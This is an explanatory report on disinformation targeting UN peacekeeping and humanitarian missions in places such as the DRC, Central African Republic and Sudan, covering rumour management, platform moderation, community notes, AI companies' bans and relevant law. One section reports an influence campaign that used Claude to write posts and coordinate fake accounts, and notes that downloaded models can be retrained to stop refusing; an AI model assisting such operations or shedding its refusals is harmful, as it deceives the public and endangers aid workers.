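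In Mambasa, about 50 people attended a MONUSCO session on disinformation on 26 June 2026. They proposed a "brigade" of residents to check rumours and spread accurate information. The president of the local youth council suggested giving young people two-way radios so that even remote villages could send alerts. MONUSCO reports that perceptions of the mission are gradually improving but gives no figures.

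Villagers can often check a local claim faster than anyone in Bunia or New York, so the proposal has merit. It is also dangerous, because rebels, who killed more than 150 civilians in the area in the first half of 2026, could easily mistake a teenager with a radio for an informer. A verification group that depends on the mission may also find it hard to confirm a true rumour about peacekeepers.

### Funding cuts

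Rumour tracking and local journalism need ongoing funding, and much of it came from the United States. According to Reporters Without Borders, USAID supported about 6,200 journalists and 707 news outlets worldwide in 2023. The US government froze that aid in early 2025. Internews, which helped write the messages in the Zimbabwean trial and has long run rumour-tracking projects, depended heavily on American funding.

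These figures show what was at risk, but not how many stations closed or how many rumours went unanswered. The damage is hard to measure because the cuts also remove the staff who would measure it. A fall in recorded rumours could mean that fewer are circulating or that fewer field staff are left to record them.

Peacekeeping missions are short of money too. The UN Department of Peace Operations wants missions to commission regular, independent surveys of local opinion, but only "within resource limitations". A mission that has to save money could drop the surveys and keep monitoring Facebook from the capital. It would then hear least from people who are not online, the majority in most places where peacekeepers work.

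In *10 Key Steps For Addressing Misinformation, Disinformation and Hate Speech* (2026), the department warns that false claims are a growing risk during withdrawals and asks missions to set aside staff and money to deal with them. UNIFIL has to find that staff and money while it prepares to leave Lebanon.

### Does a rebuttal spread the claim?

Press officers often fear that denying a rumour will introduce it to people who had never heard it. Repetition can make a statement feel familiar, and people may mistake familiarity for truth. Winters and colleagues looked for this effect among participants who held the correct belief at the start. Those who heard the version of the drama that named the falsehood were less likely than the control group to believe it at the end, so the drama appears to have protected them.

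But 94 per cent of the participants had already heard of "typhoid-malaria", the idea that the two diseases are one. The trial is therefore good evidence for naming a well-known rumour, but it provides little evidence about obscure ones. The posts on X that accused the UN of fighting alongside the RSF in Sudan reached very few people, and a televised denial would have given the accusation a far larger audience.

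A mission can reduce this risk by replying only where people are already repeating the claim. If a single village thinks vaccinators carry poison, a nurse the villagers know can answer them in person. When a rumour is only starting to spread, staff can give the facts without mentioning it, for instance by announcing what a convoy is carrying before it leaves. In Freetown this approach was probably less effective than direct debunking, but it significantly reduced the belief that typhoid and malaria always occur together.

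### When the grievance is real

Correcting false claims does not resolve legitimate complaints. If peacekeepers failed to stop a massacre, proving that they did not arm the killers does not tell survivors why the peacekeepers did not protect them. *How Strategic Information Operations Affect Peacekeeping* criticises the usual approach for treating hostile campaigns as the work of states and for focusing on countering viral falsehoods with better communications.

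Evidence from Sierra Leone suggests that improving services can work where messages may not. About two years before the Ebola epidemic of 2014, Darin Christensen, Oeindrila Dube and colleagues randomly assigned government clinics to different programmes. In one, residents met clinic staff to discuss problems and agree on improvements. In another, the best-performing staff received awards. Patients became more satisfied and used the clinics more.

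When Ebola arrived, the areas around these clinics reported more cases but had fewer deaths from the disease, especially where residents had met the staff. The researchers think that people who already trusted their clinic were more willing to report symptoms and seek treatment. The programmes began before the outbreak, so they could not have worked by debunking rumours about Ebola.

Corrections can still help. Whether false claims or grievances do more to cause attacks is still disputed, and a crowd about to open a coffin needs an answer immediately. The clinic programmes had to start long before the emergency, so a response team that arrives after the first deaths cannot reproduce them in a week, but it can involve local people in its decisions. Basile Rambaud of Mercy Corps told Newsday that trying to "impose what we think is right" on communities would lead to failure.

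An organisation can also combine a correction with a remedy. If a rumour says that burial teams steal organs, the team could deny it and let relatives watch the burial from a safe distance. The relatives would then see for themselves that the rumour was wrong, and they would take part in the funeral.

### Missions' own use of generative AI

The tools that produce fakes can also help missions with tasks such as drafting and translating replies. A UN Department of Peace Operations procedure bans lifelike synthetic media, so staff may not clone anyone's voice, even their own head of mission's to deliver a genuine message in Swahili. They may use AI to translate and subtitle videos if a person checks the result. The procedure does not otherwise cover drafting text.

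A mission that follows the ban gives up a cheap way of speaking to people in their own languages, but it can say that any lifelike AI video issued in its name is a forgery. If it published even a few harmless ones, residents would have more reason to doubt its next genuine recording.

The rules are strictest for pictures of violence, displacement and other suffering. Staff must use authentic images where they can do so safely. If a real photograph would endanger someone, they may use an AI illustration that is obviously not a photograph. They must label it permanently and get advice from specialists. In a mission, the head must approve the idea before work starts and the finished picture before publication.

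A 2023 campaign by the human rights organisation Amnesty International shows why such rules are useful. Its Norwegian branch marked the anniversary of protests in Colombia with lifelike AI images of police violence. The images carried a small label, and Amnesty said it had wanted to protect real protesters from reprisals. Photographers and others objected that invented scenes would make people doubt genuine evidence of the same abuses, and Amnesty withdrew the images. Nobody measured how much trust it lost. Drawings would have protected the protesters equally well without being mistaken for photographic evidence.

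Volunteers in Sudan use generative AI in much harder conditions. Ali, Lee and colleagues surveyed 89 members of the Emergency Response Rooms and interviewed 15 for *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026). Of the 89, 49 had used generative AI in their work. The survey spread through personal contacts, so this result can't be generalised to the network's 26,000 or more volunteers.

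Some volunteers turned to AI because the war had made it too dangerous to reach doctors or other experts. That was also when they were least able to check its answers. For some, carrying a phone was itself a risk. Others worried about entering details of the people they helped, or feared that donors would trust their reports less if AI had helped write them. These donors pay for food and medicine, so a volunteer who uses AI to write better English could end up with less money for the kitchen.

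The volunteers also pointed out that AI cannot establish by itself what is happening on the ground. When they answer a rumour that soldiers have seized a food delivery, a language model can write a fluent denial in seconds, but somebody still has to phone the driver to find out whether the rumour is true.

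## What do platforms, AI companies and the law do about it?

Social media companies can delete fake networks, remove or label false posts, limit forwarding, pay fact-checkers and cut off advertising income. AI companies can close the accounts of propagandists who use their models. The laws of war forbid some lies about aid workers. These measures depend on moderators who know the local languages, researchers with access to data, or courts that can act, and they do little in Bangui or Bunia, where these are scarce. Governments can also use laws on false information against their critics.

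### Deleting fake networks

In December 2020 Facebook (now Meta) removed rival French and Russian networks that were competing for influence in Africa. The French network had 84 Facebook accounts, six pages, nine groups and 14 Instagram accounts, and focused on the Central African Republic and Mali. Facebook linked it to people associated with the French military. One of the Russian networks had 63 Facebook accounts and 29 pages, and also focused on the Central African Republic. Facebook linked it to people connected with Yevgeny Prigozhin. The rival accounts had befriended one another, argued, and accused each other of being fake.

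Facebook acted because the accounts themselves were deceptive, regardless of whether their claims were true. This approach suits accusations against missions, since a platform can remove a network without first establishing whether a peacekeeper sold a rifle. But it did not end the Russian campaign. Fake accounts promoted paid protests against MINUSCA the following year, and in 2024 the network was still funding its radio station, which social media companies had no power to close.

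### Removing posts and limiting forwarding

According to its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm, and trusted outside organisations help identify it. TikTok removes misinformation that could cause significant harm, and YouTube bans some dangerous medical claims. Telegram's terms forbid promoting violence on public channels but contain no general rule against falsehoods.

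A post accusing kitchen volunteers of spying could meet Meta's test, but someone who understands the language and the local danger would have to see it in time. In Shambat, the drone strike came less than 48 hours after the post.

Companies publish little about who moderates content in Africa. Meta hired the outsourcing firm Sama to remove harmful Facebook posts in sub-Saharan Africa from 2019 to 2023, according to AFP's *Meta ends major contract with outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya* (2026). Africanews' *1,100 Kenyan workers face lay off as Meta ends contract with Sama* (2026) reports that almost 200 moderators sued for unfair dismissal in 2023 after Sama let them go. That number suggests a team in the hundreds for a region of more than a billion people, though it is not a full staff count. Meta ended another contract with Sama in April 2026, putting 1,100 jobs at risk, but that contract was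 for AI work, so the job losses would not show that Meta has cut moderation further.

WhatsApp cannot read private messages, so it limits how fast they spread. Since 2020, once a message has been forwarded many times, users can forward it to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that the number of these heavily forwarded messages then fell by 70 per cent. That figure covers true and false messages worldwide and does not show what happened in any conflict zone. One permitted forward can still reach a group of up to 1,024 members, and people can avoid the limit by recording a rumour again in their own voice.

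### Paying fact-checkers, or asking users

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and let users write "community notes" instead. PolitiFact reported that the decision affected ten American partners, while Meta had similar arrangements in about 119 countries. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its decisions, cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less funding.

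In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Loupia (2026) explains in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that the public cannot see the test notes and that fact-checking continues in the meantime. But Meta wants the notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

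The two systems have different effects on a post:

| | Fact-checker's rating | Community note |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An outside organisation that Meta pays | Volunteers who usually disagree with one another |
| Politicians' posts | Exempt | Covered |
| Opinions | Exempt | Covered |
| Reach of the post | Meta may reduce it | No change |
| Income | Meta may refuse the post as an advertisement | No change |

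Meta's fact-checking exemption for politicians is a serious gap for missions. A member of Mali's interim legislature shared the false helicopter video about MINUSMA, and a fact-checker's rating might not have applied to that post. Meta also pays fact-checkers only for articles they link to particular posts on its platforms, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *How Meta's fact-checking programme works*, so they would earn nothing from the programme for debunking a rumour heard only on the radio.

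African fact-checkers have few sources of income besides Meta. A Kenyan media organisation warned in TechCabal's *Meta's fact-checking pivot may fuel disinformation and threaten hundreds of jobs* (2025) that fact-checkers on the continent could lose a major source of funding. *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom*, by Huang and Varnham O'Regan, reports that Meta had also been reducing what it pays news organisations to check claims on WhatsApp. Some organisations lost American aid money at the same time.

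### Would community notes work in a war?

Meta's notes use an algorithm developed by X. Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's, and the algorithm publishes a note only if enough people who have disagreed in the past rate it helpful. This makes it harder for one political camp to control the system. But the algorithm identifies disagreement only from past ratings, so it may detect the wrong division. An expert told the Oversight Board that contributors in a country split between liberals and conservatives might instead divide over a football star. In the eastern DRC, people on both sides of a trivial split could approve a note that maligned an ethnic minority.

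Meta announced that after a year and a half in the United States, Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors, who had produced more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that the notes on Instagram covered just 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

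One study cited by the Oversight Board found that X published 8.3 per cent of proposed community notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another found that users never saw the accurate notes that contributors had proposed for 74 per cent of misleading posts. Notes can substantially reduce engagement with a post once people see them, but they can appear too late to prevent harm. The polio hoax in Peshawar filled hospitals within hours.

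The Board advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries with a crisis or protracted conflict, persistent obstacles to internet access, or a history of large disinformation networks. The Central African Republic, the DRC and Sudan would each be excluded on at least one of these grounds. Language is another obstacle, because in March 2026 the system worked in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese, but not in Arabic, Swahili, Lingala or Sango.

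Meta has promised to implement the Board's advice only "in part". It will consider the criteria and report to the Board on its progress, but has not committed to keeping notes out of every country at war. If Meta followed the advice and kept notes out of conflict zones, but also stopped paying fact-checkers everywhere, Facebook users in Bunia would have neither. The Board has since urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes.

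### Advertising income and access to data

Platforms can also make lies less profitable. X stops sharing advertising income from a post once it has a community note, whereas Meta's notes have no financial effect. Neither policy would have stopped the Indonesian pages that recycled Sudanese war propaganda, because those pages earned money from subscriptions and viewers' gifts.

Outsiders now find it harder to check whether any of these policies work. X ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and aid organisations used to see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most newsrooms. A fact-checker at a commercial radio station in Bangui may therefore see less than she could in 2020. Without independent data, outsiders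 have almost no way to test a platform's claim that it has removed most false posts about a mission.

### AI companies and downloadable models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft look for customers who use their models in influence operations, close the accounts and publish reports on some of the cases, including OpenAI's report on STOIC. In October 2024 OpenAI also described "Stop News", an operation of Russian origin that used the company's models to write in English and French for audiences in West Africa and Britain.

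In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a company that sold influence campaigns to several clients. One campaign promoted Kenyan politicians. The company used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write posts and to decide when about 100 fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts reached tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral.

When an AI company bans the operators of a disinformation campaign, the ban slows them down, and details in the company's reports, such as shared links, can help social media companies find their accounts. But the operators can register again under another name or switch to another company. The reports cover only what companies detect and choose to publish, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such operations are. Some companies watermark the images and audio their models generate, but this helps only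 if the watermark survives.

None of this works well for models that anyone can download. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, so a user can run the model offline on a private computer. The developer then cannot see the requests, close an account or recall the copies. A user can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and can delete the code that adds a watermark. A licence may forbid disinformation, but the developer can enforce it only after finding out who broke it. Social media companies can still act against the fake accounts that spread the disinformation.

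Missions have legitimate uses for the same models. An aid organisation can run one in an office without a reliable internet connection and avoid sending confidential information to a foreign company.

### What the laws of war forbid

No treaty on the laws of war prohibits disinformation as such. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists misinformation among the permitted "ruses of war". An army may lie about where its tanks are, as long as the lie does not break another rule.

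Several other rules protect missions:

- Parties to a conflict must respect and protect humanitarian relief personnel and their supplies.
- They must allow rapid and unimpeded passage of impartial relief for civilians in need, although they may inspect it.
- They must not encourage violations of the laws of war.
- They must not attack peacekeepers who are entitled to protection as civilians. Deliberately attacking such peacekeepers or aid workers is a war crime.

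Lawyers at the ICRC argue that the duty to "respect and protect" covers more than physical attacks. On this reading, a commander who falsely tells his fighters that an ambulance carries weapons, so that they will block it or shoot at it, breaks the law even before anyone fires. It is less clear whether an army breaks the law by inventing a corruption scandal to discourage a charity's donors. The charity may have to close a clinic as a result, but the lie does not directly obstruct a convoy or incite violence.

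States have not agreed on how the laws of war apply to digital activities in armed conflict. In 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which states attend, recorded "a diversity of views" on the question, according to the ICRC, IFRC and Swiss Red Cross.

These rules also do not cover many people who spread false claims. They bind the parties to a conflict and people whose acts are connected with it, but not a frightened neighbour who repeats a story about poisoned food, or a website owner seeking advertising income. They do not apply during an epidemic in a country at peace. Even in a war, a prosecutor would have to prove who made the claim, what they intended and how it contributed to an attack. That would be difficult in the Shambat case, where even the role of the person who posted the accusation is unclear.

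### The Security Council and the Red Cross

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2686 in June 2023. The resolution deals mainly with hate speech, racism and extremism, which the Council recognised can help to cause or prolong wars. The Council asked UN peace operations to monitor and report on them, but set no penalties. Human rights organisations objected that the resolution did not define "extremism", a word that governments often apply to peaceful opponents.

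Resolution 2730, adopted in May 2024, addresses the problem more directly. It condemns disinformation, information manipulation and incitement to violence against humanitarian and UN personnel. It also encourages states and the UN to take "appropriate actions", but lets governments decide what is appropriate.

The Red Cross movement has been drafting its own resolution. In December 2025, the ICRC, IFRC and Swiss Red Cross circulated an outline for comment, *Building the Movement's strategic and operational preparedness*, which proposed a paragraph recalling that the laws of war limit the information warring parties may spread. Their June 2026 draft omits that paragraph and concentrates on training, early warning and support for volunteers. According to an accompanying document, the resolution is not meant to create legal obligations or judge violations.

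The draft was prepared for the movement's Council of Delegates, scheduled for 3–4 December 2026 in Geneva, according to the Council's *Documents*. The Council consists of the ICRC, the IFRC and the national societies, so adoption would guide their work without binding any army or technology company. However, the draft asks for harmful information to be a key topic at the next International Conference, where the movement could seek commitments from states.

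### European rules, African users

The European Union has the most detailed rules for platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health and public debate, and to give qualified researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

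These duties concern risks within the EU. If false claims about an Ebola clinic spread only in Ituri, the Act does not require Meta to do anything about them. Companies must publish how many moderators they have for each of the EU's official languages, which include French but not Lingala, Sango or Bambara. A researcher might get data on a Congolese campaign if it also targeted Congolese people in Belgium, but not just because it endangered people in Bunia.

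The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic media in a form that software can read, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, though EU lawmakers have moved to give companies more time for generators already on the market. The Act doesn't cover someone in Bangui who makes a deepfake for a local audience. It could still help there if companies find it easier to mark everything their generators produce, wherever the customer lives. The marking duty also covers openly downloadable systems, but users can remove the mark.

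### Laws against false news

Where European rules do not reach, stronger national laws are unlikely to fill the gap in many countries with missions, because the government that would enforce those laws is itself a party to the conflict or a source of false claims. UN experts traced the 2020 campaign against MINUSCA employees to people close to the Central African government, so giving that government the power to punish falsehoods would not have protected the employees.

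In September 2023 Congolese police arrested the journalist Stanis Bujakera over an article in the magazine *Jeune Afrique*, published without his name, that implicated military intelligence in the killing of an opposition politician. A court convicted him of offences that included spreading false rumours, and he spent six months in prison. In 2020 Ethiopia used its new disinformation law to charge Yayesew Shimelis, a journalist who had reported that the government was preparing 200,000 graves for victims of COVID-19. Prosecuting him could discourage other journalists from reporting on an epidemic, even if his report was wrong.

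Platforms' cooperation with governments carries a similar risk. Since 2024 Telegram has been willing to give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who break its rules, in response to valid legal requests. This could identify someone who organises attacks on aid workers, but it could also expose a resident who anonymously reports abuses by soldiers, if a court treats the report as a crime.

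Governments also cut off the internet, saying they want to stop falsehoods. The Congolese government did so for almost three weeks after the election of December 2018, and an official said the aim was to stop people from spreading invented results. The shutdown came during an Ebola epidemic in North Kivu, and people there also lost a way of checking rumours about the disease.
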